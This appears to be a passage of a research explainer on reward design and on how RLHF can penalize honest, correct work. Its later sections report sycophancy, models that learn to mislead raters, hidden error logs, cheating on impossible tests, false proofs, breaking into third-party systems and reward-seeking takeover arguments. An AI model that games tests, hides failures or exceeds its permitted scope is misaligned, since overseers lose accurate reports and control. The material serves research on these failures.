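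Sunehag and colleagues addressed this by learning a separate value for each agent, with the values adding up to the team's. In a range of two-player maze tasks, this worked much better than training the agents independently or as a single central learner. The method suits tasks in which the agents' contributions roughly add up. They don't in the climbing game, where the sum that best fits the nine payoffs is still highest when both players choose c.

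### What would the team have earned without this agent?

A *difference reward* pays each agent for its own contribution:

difference reward = team reward − team reward if this agent had taken a default action.

The default is often to do nothing. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, work on a program and share a reward equal to the change in the number of tests it passes. A's edits make three more tests pass, B's break five others, and C does nothing.

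| Agent | Team reward | Team reward without the agent | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −5 | +3 |
| B | −2 | +3 | −5 |
| C | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The team reward penalizes A for B's mistake, while the difference reward is positive for A's correct work. The difference reward also gives C nothing when the others succeed. An agent cannot influence the amount subtracted, so, as in the wagering pools, subtracting it doesn't change which of the agent's actions is best.

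A difference reward makes learning easier, especially in large teams, because it subtracts the part of the shared reward that other agents cause. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes a problem in which 168 agents each choose a night, and predicts that a single shared reward would teach each agent little. If all the agents affected the reward independently and equally, one agent's choice would explain only 0.6% of the reward's variation.

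Designers need to know what reward the team would have received if the agent had acted differently. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) explains that working this out requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that they can reset and run again with a default action. Choosing the default can also be difficult. *Aristocrat utility* instead subtracts the average team reward over the actions the agent might have taken under its own policy. COMA trains a central model to estimate the values it needs for this comparison.

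Difference rewards can also penalize useful work when agents duplicate each other. If two agents independently fix the same bug, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero. Difference rewards don't solve the climbing game either. If c is the default action and the partner chooses at random, player 1's difference reward averages −8 for a and 0 for c. The penalty is correct, because a was a bad choice given what the partner did.

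### One score for a whole answer

The steps of a long answer are like team members who act in turn. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so training on a failed answer makes its correct steps less likely along with its mistake.

Suppose an answer has ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, and one wrong step makes the whole answer fail. About 40% of answers will fail (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A failed answer contains 8.8 correct steps on average, so nearly nine-tenths of the penalized steps are correct.

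Right steps still come out ahead, because they also appear in every successful answer. In a large group, a successful answer has an advantage of +0.82 and a failed one −1.22. An answer containing a given right step succeeds if the other nine are right, which happens 63% of the time. The step's average advantage is therefore

0.63 × 0.82 − 0.37 × 1.22 ≈ +0.06.

A wrong step always gets −1.22. Outcome rewards thus penalize 37% of right steps in an instance, but none in expectation.

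An average of +0.06 is small compared with swings of about 1 in either direction, so the model needs many samples to learn from it. Longer answers make this worse. If an answer has 50 steps, each right 99% of the time, roughly the same share of answers fail, but a right step's average advantage is only a fifth as large.

A correct step can earn less on average than a worse one when it leads to work that the model cannot yet do reliably. Suppose a model can start a problem with a sound general method, which it currently completes correctly 20% of the time, or guess from a pattern, which works 30% of the time. Outcome rewards favour guessing, even if practice would raise the general method's success rate to 90%. The sound first step is penalized on average until the model improves at the later steps, which play the same role as the unreliable partner in the climbing game.

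Experiments suggest that making right steps in failed answers less likely usually does limited harm. Zhu and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters only by making their wrong answers less likely. The models improved whether they had one attempt at a problem or as many as 256, and often matched or beat models trained with GRPO. This may work because right steps gain relative to wrong ones. In the ten-step example, such training makes every wrong step less likely but does the same to only 37% of right ones.

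Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, also used failed answers for training. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with a group of 16 attempts per question, all the attempts failed in nearly 45% of groups early on and in about 35% at the end. To get a signal from these groups, they gave wrong answers lower rewards when the model was more confident in them. This improved results on MATH for both models they tested, mostly on the harder problems.

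### When correct answers lose probability

Training that makes a wrong answer less likely can also make a right one less likely, because right and wrong answers share wording and one network produces both. The ten-step calculation leaves this out because it assumes that training can adjust each step separately.

GRPO in its original form can penalize a correct step because it divides each response's update by the response's length. Suppose two right answers of 2,000 tokens and two wrong answers of 1,000 tokens begin with the same correct step. The right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, so each token of that step receives two updates weighted +1/2,000 and two weighted −1/1,000. The net update makes the step less likely, although it is correct and half the answers containing it succeeded. If the wrong answers were longer than the right ones, the net update would make the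 step more likely.

The effect is better known from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of responses to increase the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's. That ratio can rise while both probabilities fall. If the preferred response drops from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 8% to 1%, the ratio rises from 1.25 to 5, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair.

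Razin and colleagues named this *likelihood displacement* and traced it to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations. In their simplest example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In a more serious case, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Filtering out the pairs with the most similar representations made this drop smaller.

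In 2025, Deng and colleagues reported a milder version of this problem in GRPO. During training, the probability of some correct responses barely rose, or even fell. The researchers attributed this to penalizing every token of a wrong response equally. Their remedy compares wrong responses with the correct ones in the same group and weakens the penalty on tokens whose suppression would make the correct ones less likely. It improved mathematics results for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

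A fall in probability after one update may not last. Wang and colleagues followed DPO through whole training runs and found that, on prompts related to the training data but outside it, negative updates at first moved the model away from the responses it eventually gave, and later towards them. Unlike DPO, GRPO keeps sampling new responses, so if a correct answer loses probability but still appears in later samples, the grader can reward it again.

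### Scoring each step

Developers can avoid penalizing a whole answer for one mistake by scoring its steps separately with *process rewards*. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO did better with step scores than with outcome scores alone. But Feng and colleagues describe evaluating intermediate steps as labour-intensive and hard to automate accurately.

Grading errors accumulate across steps. If a step grader accepts 95% of correct steps, it rejects at least one step in 40% of flawless ten-step answers. A scheme that requires every step to pass would penalize correct answers as often as the model in the earlier example made real mistakes.

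Rewarding each correct step also rewards padding. If each correct step earns 1 point and a correct final answer earns 10, a correct ten-step solution earns 20 points. A response that states 25 true but useless facts and never solves the problem earns 25.

A better scheme rewards each step for how much it changes the chance of success. *COSAC* (2026) derives such a reward for teams whose members act in turn. Later members react to earlier ones, so their actions can't be held fixed, as an ordinary difference reward requires. *COSAC* instead takes the team reward and subtracts the reward expected before the agent's turn, given the actions taken so far. Averaged over what happens later, this equals the change in expected team reward caused by the agent's own choice.

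In the ten-step example, the chance of success starts at 60%. If the model gets six steps right and the seventh wrong, the six right steps raise that chance to 81% and together earn +0.22. The seventh reduces it to zero and earns −0.81, and the last three earn nothing. Each right step before the mistake now earns a positive reward, even though the final answer is wrong. Padding earns nothing because it doesn't change the chance of success.

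This scheme needs an estimate of the chance of success after each step. A language model can restart from any point in its answer, so developers can sample several completions from there and count how many succeed. But the estimates are noisy. The first right step raises the chance of success by only 3 percentage points, while the difference between two estimates based on 16 completions each has a standard error of about 17 points, so the step would appear to lower the chance more than a third of the time. The 81-point drop caused by the wrong seventh step would be unmistakable. Sampling completions is therefore much better at finding mistakes than at crediting individual right steps.

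Even exact estimates would penalize the sound general method in the earlier example, because they measure how well the *current* model can finish what it has started. If a stronger model wrote the completions, that first step could get a positive reward, but the weaker model would still have to learn the remaining steps before it could use the method successfully.

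## When do human raters penalize honest reports?

Human raters penalize honest reports when they prefer agreement, when they treat an admission of doubt as a sign of a bad answer, and when they can't see or check what the model did. RLHF turns their ratings into a reward, so a model can earn more by endorsing a user's mistake, sounding sure, or hiding a failure than by telling the truth.

### From choices to scores

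In RLHF, raters usually compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model whose scores reproduce those choices as closely as possible. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

probability that raters choose A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

A wins 50% of the time when the scores are equal and 73% of the time when it leads by 1 point. Fitting calculates the lead from the raters' choices. If raters choose A 60% of the time, A's lead must be log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.

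This calculation gives the higher score to whichever response raters choose more often, whether or not it is true. A true response still scores higher if raters wrongly reject it 40% of the time. But if they choose a false, agreeable response 60% of the time, that response scores higher, and collecting more comparisons only makes the fit to their choices more exact.

Training can then turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what happens when a user states a false belief and the model can either endorse it or correct it. Suppose every endorsement has the same score, 0.41 above every correction. With a KL penalty of weight β, full optimization gives

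final odds of endorsing = starting odds × e^(0.41/β).

A model that endorses the belief 20% of the time before training endorses it 27% of the time afterwards if β is 1. If β is 0.1, the figure rises to 94%, even though the raters were split 60 to 40. Training changes a model much less if it almost never endorsed the belief to begin with.

When scores vary within each kind of response, the strength of the raters' preferences matters as well as their direction. Suppose there are ten possible corrections, and raters prefer an endorsement to each of nine of them 55% of the time, but to the tenth only 2% of the time. The average correction then scores about 0.21 higher than the endorsement, although raters lean towards the endorsement in nine pairs out of ten. Under light optimization, training favours correcting the user. As optimization gets heavier, the result depends more on the few highest-scoring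 responses, whether those are endorsements or corrections.

### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse whatever the user believes. A 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness and other qualities.

More recent reward models still have this fault. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion to each, and generated 64 responses that endorsed the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Shapira and colleagues then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more responses made the model more sycophantic on the prompts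 where endorsements scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. Preference training would therefore have favoured the truth on most of these prompts.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, using only questions on which each model scored the right answer highest when the user suggested nothing. This excluded errors the models would have made without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. The oldest model had the highest rate, but one of the newer ones reached 58%.

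People also rate replies more highly when the replies agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than other replies, both in hypothetical scenarios and in live conversations. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, because that person may hold the mistaken belief that the response affirms. They haven't tested this, but it fits what happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

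Adding more raters doesn't help if they all have the same bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this can happen when raters work under the same conditions, and that the usual quality check, which looks for disagreement between raters, won't detect it.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for any response that endorses a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is 0.41 in the example above. With that penalty, the model would still endorse the belief 20% of the time, as it did before training. To apply the penalty, developers need to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect endorsement, even when it is implied. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their version, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from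 the reward reduced sycophancy.

### Marking down doubt

Raters and reward models also tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a public reward model to score different openings for answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatically confident ones 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" −1.86. In the human preference data used to train that reward model, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

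The reward model's penalty seems far larger than the raters'. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 5.89 points corresponds to odds of about 360 to 1, while the raters' preference was close to even. The comparison is rough because the two measurements used different kinds of text. The human figures also don't control for correctness, and hedged texts may have been worse in other ways.

Fein and colleagues did control for correctness. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of right answers and left the wrong answers plain. This reduced the five reward models' accuracy at picking the right answer by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models favoured the plain one over the hedged one. Training a language model on these scores would give it no incentive to admit doubt, whether or not its answer was right.

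Language models that act as judges can make the same mistake. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test in which the judge only has to check whether a response matches a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of correct answers written by GPT-4, but only 73.7% of the same answers with a hedge added. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo showed no such bias. In another comparison, Llama-3-70B preferred a stronger model's responses to a weaker model's 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to the stronger model's responses reduced this to 22.8%.

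Human judges given the reference answer barely reacted to hedging. Nine people each marked 100 EMBER answers, with 87.3% accuracy on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. The test is small, but it suggests that people mark down hedged answers mainly when they can't check the answer and have to use the writer's confidence as a clue.

A rater with no other information would be right to use that clue and choose the unhedged answer. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2% of the time. But when the rater's choice becomes a reward, a model can raise its score by dropping the hedge without changing the answer. Hedges are already scarce where they would be most useful, since 75.3% of the wrong answers in that study had none.

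Fein and colleagues found a partial fix. They compared a reward model's internal activations on hedged and plain versions of the same answers, took the average difference as a direction that represents hedging, and removed that direction before the model computed its score. The corrected models favoured plain answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they had got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model on the corrected scores, so the effect on a policy is unknown. The technique failed for sycophancy because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused some other loss.

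### Answers that raters can't check

A rater who wants the truth can still reward a convincing falsehood. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models and measured the effect on people's judgments. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was right. The other wrote programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to test. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

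The question-answering model was trained with one of two reward models. One was fitted to human judgments of similar arguments, and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. There were too few human ratings for programming, so the reward there was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests. This reward imitated how evaluators checked programs, and it matched their ratings almost as well as one evaluator's ratings matched another's.

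| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random between the two options. They put in no less effort after the model was trained, since they still used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs.

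The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators couldn't follow, so they relied on a few simple tests, which the code passed. In one case, the program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and the one it wrote after training passed only 26.8%. Evaluators preferred the later program because it passed every test they wrote, while the earlier one was clearly organized and they could easily find its mistake.

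### Hiding the error log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what happened. In the paper's model, a rater sees some observations, forms a belief about the events behind them, and scores the agent by the expected value of those events under that belief. RLHF therefore favours the policy that looks best given the rater's beliefs.

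In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a package of programming tools. The rater sees only a log. Installing the driver earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, but a failed CUDA installation loses 5. The agent can hide a failure by adding a command that suppresses error messages. The rater would object to this, so a hidden failure loses 6 points instead of 5. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped after the driver or hid a failure. Suppose the rater thinks the two are equally likely.

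| What happened after the driver installation | True value | What the log has on CUDA | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | Success message | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | Error message | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | Nothing | −2 |
| Agent stopped | 1 | Nothing | −2 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an agent that shows its errors has a true value of 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.5, and the rater gives it the same score. Suppressing errors lowers the true value to 3.0 but raises the score to 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 2 = 4.5, so RLHF trains the agent to hide failures. On average, the rater penalizes the honest error log despite disliking concealment and never misreading the log.

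Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the policy gains by making the rater overestimate its performance. A more suspicious rater could prevent it here. If the rater believes that a silent log means a hidden failure with probability s, the log scores 1 − 6s. That is lower than the −4 for a visible error only when s exceeds 5/6, or about 83%.

But a suspicious rater also penalizes agents that have hidden nothing. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver and collect 1 point. If the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, stopping scores −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors shown scores −2.5, which is its true value. RLHF then trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't concealing anything. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*: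 the policy sacrifices real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to plan what comes next.

A second example shows that there may be no right level of trust for a rater to place in a silent log. An agent has installed Python, worth 1 point, and can try to install NumPy, a mathematics library, which succeeds half the time. A success adds 5 points and a failure costs 1. The normal log records only failures, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. A detailed log would show the success, but reading it costs the rater 1 point. The best policy is to install NumPy with the normal log, for an average of 3 points. If the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that silence means success, doing nothing scores 5.5 and installing with the normal log scores 2.75,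 so the agent learns to do nothing. If the rater thinks the chance is 10%, installing with the detailed log scores highest, at 2.5, so the agent learns to produce text that nobody wants. Installing with the normal log never scores highest, because doing nothing always produces the same silent log without the risk of a visible failure.

Lang and colleagues prove that whenever partial observation leads RLHF to a suboptimal policy, that policy must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation and that the rater's beliefs don't adjust to the policy. A rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved would score it correctly on average, but real raters don't have that knowledge.

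### What the model knows and what the rater believes

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the most general version of the problem. In its example, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner looks for actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looked fine whatever had really happened. The model may internally represent the tampering, since it affects what the cameras show. The problem is to train the model to report it.

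The obvious way to train a model to report honestly is to ask it questions and reward the answers that human raters think are right. This penalizes honest reports whenever the raters are mistaken. Suppose raters judge 100 scenes and are wrong about two because someone has tampered with the camera. A model that reports what it knows matches their judgment 98 times, while a model that reports what a rater would believe matches it all 100 times.

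Removing the raters' mistakes from the training data doesn't solve the problem. If developers use only the 98 scenes that raters judged correctly, both kinds of model get full marks, so training could produce either one. The difference would appear only on scenes too hard for raters to judge, which is where people would most need an honest report. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved.

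Reading a model's internal activations might reveal whether it is misleading people without requiring it to answer truthfully. Wen and colleagues tried this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the models that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF.

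### Giving raters more to go on

The best-supported remedy is to give raters better information. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on true correctness instead of imitated human judgment, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This requires someone who already has the right answers or has the means to find them.

Occasional thorough checks can substitute for complete information if the penalty for concealment is large enough. In the CUDA example, suppose an auditor examines some of the agent's runs and scores each hidden failure at its true value of −5. The auditor would have to examine more than two-thirds of the runs to make hiding a failure score worse than showing it. If the agent loses another 20 points for each hidden failure the auditor finds, examining 9% of runs is enough. But audits can't help with mistakes that the auditor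 can't detect.

Developers can instead correct for what raters don't see. Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into the reward model, and in simulations this produced the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. They attributed one of the three successes to luck. In the case that still failed, a successful CUDA installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the method couldn't infer from the rater's choices how much each outcome was worth. The method also needs an accurate account of what raters believe, which the simulations supplied but real developers would have to estimate.

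In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. But Wen and colleagues note that most research on debate and other ways of assisting raters hasn't tested them on errors that training has made hard to spot. An opponent can expose a false claim only by pointing to something the judge can check.

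Replacing human raters with models could increase the penalty for expressing doubt, although Shapira and colleagues see it as a way to avoid inheriting human bias. In the EMBER tests, most model judges marked down hedged answers that people with the same reference answer accepted.

Developers can also reward a model's report on its work separately from the work itself, and have used this approach to train models to confess. In the CUDA example, the agent would still lose points for the failed installation, but admitting the failure would lose it no more points and would earn the reward for an accurate report. However, the grader of the report needs information beyond the log. If the log doesn't show what happened, a rater who sees nothing else might believe a false report that the agent had stopped after the driver, and so reward it.

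## What does a model learn when correct or honest work cannot earn the reward?

A model that can't earn the reward through correct or honest work may memorize a wrong answer, cheat to pass the tests, or leave the failure out of its report. When a grader is designed to reward wrong answers, the model can also start to misbehave on unrelated tasks. Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes models more likely to act on what they believe the grader rewards, but no experiment has isolated penalties for correct work as the cause.

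### Computing 24 and writing 48

One problem in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 asked for the area of a triangle. The right answer was 24, but the problem was mislabelled, so 48 earned a higher reward. Anthropic's system card for the model (February 2026), a report on its testing, reproduces part of the model's output. The model calculated an area of 24 but wrote 48, then repeatedly noticed the error, corrected it and wrote 48 again. At one point it blamed a demon. Its final response derived 24 but gave 48 in the answer box. Anthropic calls this *answer thrashing* and often saw it on problems where the training label was wrong.

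To find the source of the 48, Anthropic used an *attribution graph*, which traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it. The graph led to a feature that promotes the output "48" and was already active while the model was processing the problem statement. Anthropic also used an *activation oracle*, which describes a model's internal activity in words. For one token of the problem statement, its descriptions included "the standard answer is 48". Because the 48 was present before the model began its working, a slip in the working can't explain it. Memorization is the best explanation, although this analysis covers only one transcript.

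Rewarding whole responses could produce this split. If the model derives 24 but then answers 48, matching the wrong label, the whole response is rewarded, including the sound derivation. Correctly labelled geometry problems reinforce the same method, while only this problem reinforces the answer 48. The model can therefore keep the sound method and memorize 48 as an exception. Rahman and colleagues saw a similar mismatch between reasoning and answer in Llama models trained on mostly wrong answer keys.

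In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of transcripts, around 70% less often than in the training of Opus 4.6. This implies a rate of about 0.03% for the older model. Mythos Preview usually recovered, but occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer. Anthropic also corrected its earlier explanation. Wrong labels aren't always the cause, because the model also thrashed over things like variable names in code. Memorized sequences of any kind may be able to trigger it.

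These rates cover only visible conflict, so they miss cases where a model answered 48 without deriving 24, or invented working to fit 48. The low rate therefore doesn't measure how often models learn wrong answers from wrong labels.

Anthropic discusses thrashing in the model welfare section of each system card because internal features associated with panic and frustration were active during some episodes. However, the panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning with no sign of distress. It is also uncertain whether the concept of welfare applies to the model at all.

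### Tasks that only cheating can pass

In programming tasks, the tests can contradict the instructions, so only code that breaks the instructions passes. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built such tasks in *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often models cheat. They had a language model alter the tests in SWE-bench and in LiveCodeBench, a set of short algorithmic problems. In the *one-off* version, one test requires a wrong value, for example 5 where the function should return 4. In the *conflicting* version, the tests require both 4 and 5. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered tests that passed with the original solution or with no change to the code.

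Zhong and colleagues instructed the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed, so any pass meant the model had cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized the test inputs, or returned an object that counts as equal to anything. A function could pass conflicting tests by counting its calls and returning 4 the first time and 5 the second.

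Cheating depended heavily on the instructions and on whether the model could end the task.

| Conflicting tasks | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone | over 85% | over 85% |
| LiveCodeBench, also told to stop and explain any flawed test | 1% | 33% |
| SWE-bench, with similarly strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| SWE-bench, with a way to end the task | 9% | 12% |

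In the standard SWE-bench set-up, a model had to continue for a fixed number of turns and received feedback after each failed submission. It had instructions to stop, but stopping did not end the task. Zhong and colleagues then let models request human intervention, which ended the run at once. Cheating fell by more than three-quarters for both OpenAI models, and their performance on the original tasks dropped only slightly. Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated on 50% of the conflicting tasks, changed much less. Ending the run also removes later chances to cheat, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from a greater tendency to report problems.

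These experiments tested already trained models and did not train any on impossible tasks. Suppose such training gave a reward of 0 for an honest stop and 1 for a successful cheat. A policy that cheated only on impossible tasks would match an honest policy on all other tasks and earn more reward overall, however rare the impossible tasks were.

A penalty for detected cheating can reverse this. If a monitor catches a share *d* of cheats and each one caught loses P points, cheating earns (1 − d) − dP on average. That is below zero only when

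P > (1 − d)/d.

Zhong and colleagues found that language models acting as monitors caught 42% to 65% of the cheating on the SWE-bench tasks. To deter cheating, the penalty would have to exceed 1.4 points if the monitor catches 42% of it, or 0.54 points if it catches 65%. This assumes that the policy doesn't learn to evade the monitor and that the monitor doesn't accuse honest solutions.

### Broken tools and missing exits

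A task can be impossible even without contradictory tests. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview had to prove an unprovable algebraic inequality. The model quickly identified that the problem was underspecified, but tried to prove the inequality anyway. It then settled for a trivial special case, setting the free variables to zero, reworked that approach 56 times, and confidently presented an incorrect proof.

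In another case, the model needed a command-line tool that returned no output. It made 847 attempts, some with elaborate workarounds such as sending data through internet address lookups, and then drafted an apology for being unable to answer. The same model had made a false claim at the end of the earlier impossible task, and two transcripts are too few to tell which response is more typical. It may have reported its failure honestly here because a missing answer is harder to disguise than a flawed proof.

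A model that can't finish its task may also do harm outside it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic later built a test exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. In that exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

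Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix and remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour, but it did not trace the incidents to such environments. It found no single root cause for one of the faults involved, a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real. This tendency did not become more common during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it.

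Models can also finish what they can of a task and not report what went wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two of its tests, its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Rewarding work that looks finished could teach this habit, as in the CUDA example, but OpenAI's result doesn't establish the cause.

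### A separate reward for the report

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes the confession training mentioned earlier. After answering, the model writes a separate *confession* about whether it followed its instructions. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer.

The table applies this to an impossible programming task, with 1 point for passing the tests and 1 point for an honest confession.

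| What the model does | Reward for the task | Reward for the confession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and reports the contradiction | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheats and admits it | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cheats and hides it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A model earns more by admitting a cheat than by hiding it. The rewards for the task and the confession have to be separate, because if admitting the cheat lost the model its point for the task, both choices would earn 1 and it would have no incentive to confess. But cheating and admitting it still earns more than stopping honestly. Confessions therefore reveal cheating without making it less rewarding, and developers still have to repair the task or its tests.

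Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it misbehaved without admitting it in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often it confesses, so a low value alone doesn't show that the model confessed to most of its misbehaviour. Training improved the honesty of the confessions only modestly.

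Even if a grader can check the confession, a model can't admit a mistake it hasn't detected. If it had memorized 48 and never derived 24, it could honestly report that it knew of no problem.

Rewarding a model for honestly stopping has the same drawback as giving credit for abstention, because the model may call a task impossible when it is merely hard. Developers could avoid this by adding some tasks known to be impossible and rewarding reports of impossibility only on those. If a correct report and a successful attempt each earn 1 point, and honest attempts succeed on 60% of possible tasks, reporting is worthwhile when the chance that the task is impossible exceeds 37.5%. An undetected cheat would still earn at least as much as reporting.

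### Does the damage spread beyond the task?

Rewarding a model for wrong answers in one area can make it misaligned in others, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model o3-mini, with graders that rewarded incorrect answers in a narrow area. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and the effect was stronger in a version without safety training. In some of its reasoning, the model described itself as playing a "bad boy" persona. The researchers found that fine-tuning on a few hundred benign examples could make a misaligned model behave well again.

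Reward hacking can have a similar effect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. The post *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports wider misalignment in Olmo-7B, a small open model, after it learned to hack its reward during reinforcement learning.

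How a model interprets the rewarded act seems to affect what it learns. In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so the rewarded behaviour no longer conflicts with the instructions. Højmark and colleagues note that this partly prevents the wider misbehaviour, although undesirable effects can remain.

That makes it hard to extend these results to ordinary grading errors. OpenAI's graders rewarded incorrectness, so a model could earn the reward by giving bad answers in general. An accidental error in an answer key rewards one mistake on one question, while most other questions still reward correct answers. Reward hacking is different too, because the model gets credit for evading the task. Zhu and Kang trained models on answer keys that were entirely wrong, but they measured the effect on accuracy, not on behaviour in other areas.

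A model that derived 24 but deliberately wrote 48 to earn the reward would be closer to a reward hacker. The model in the thrashing transcript doesn't fit that description, since it kept trying to write 24. Recalling a memorized answer and deliberately writing whatever the grader rewards can earn the same reward on this problem, but they could lead to very different behaviour on a new one.

### The argument that penalized honesty favours reward-seeking

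*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) argues that training can select for a model that deliberately pursues reward. In Cotra's scenario, people train a highly capable model on a wide range of tasks and reward it for work they rate well. Sometimes the raters are mistaken and prefer a pleasing falsehood to an unwelcome truth, so a consistently honest model loses reward. A model can avoid this loss by predicting what the raters will reward, which Cotra calls "playing the training game", and it scores just as well everywhere else.

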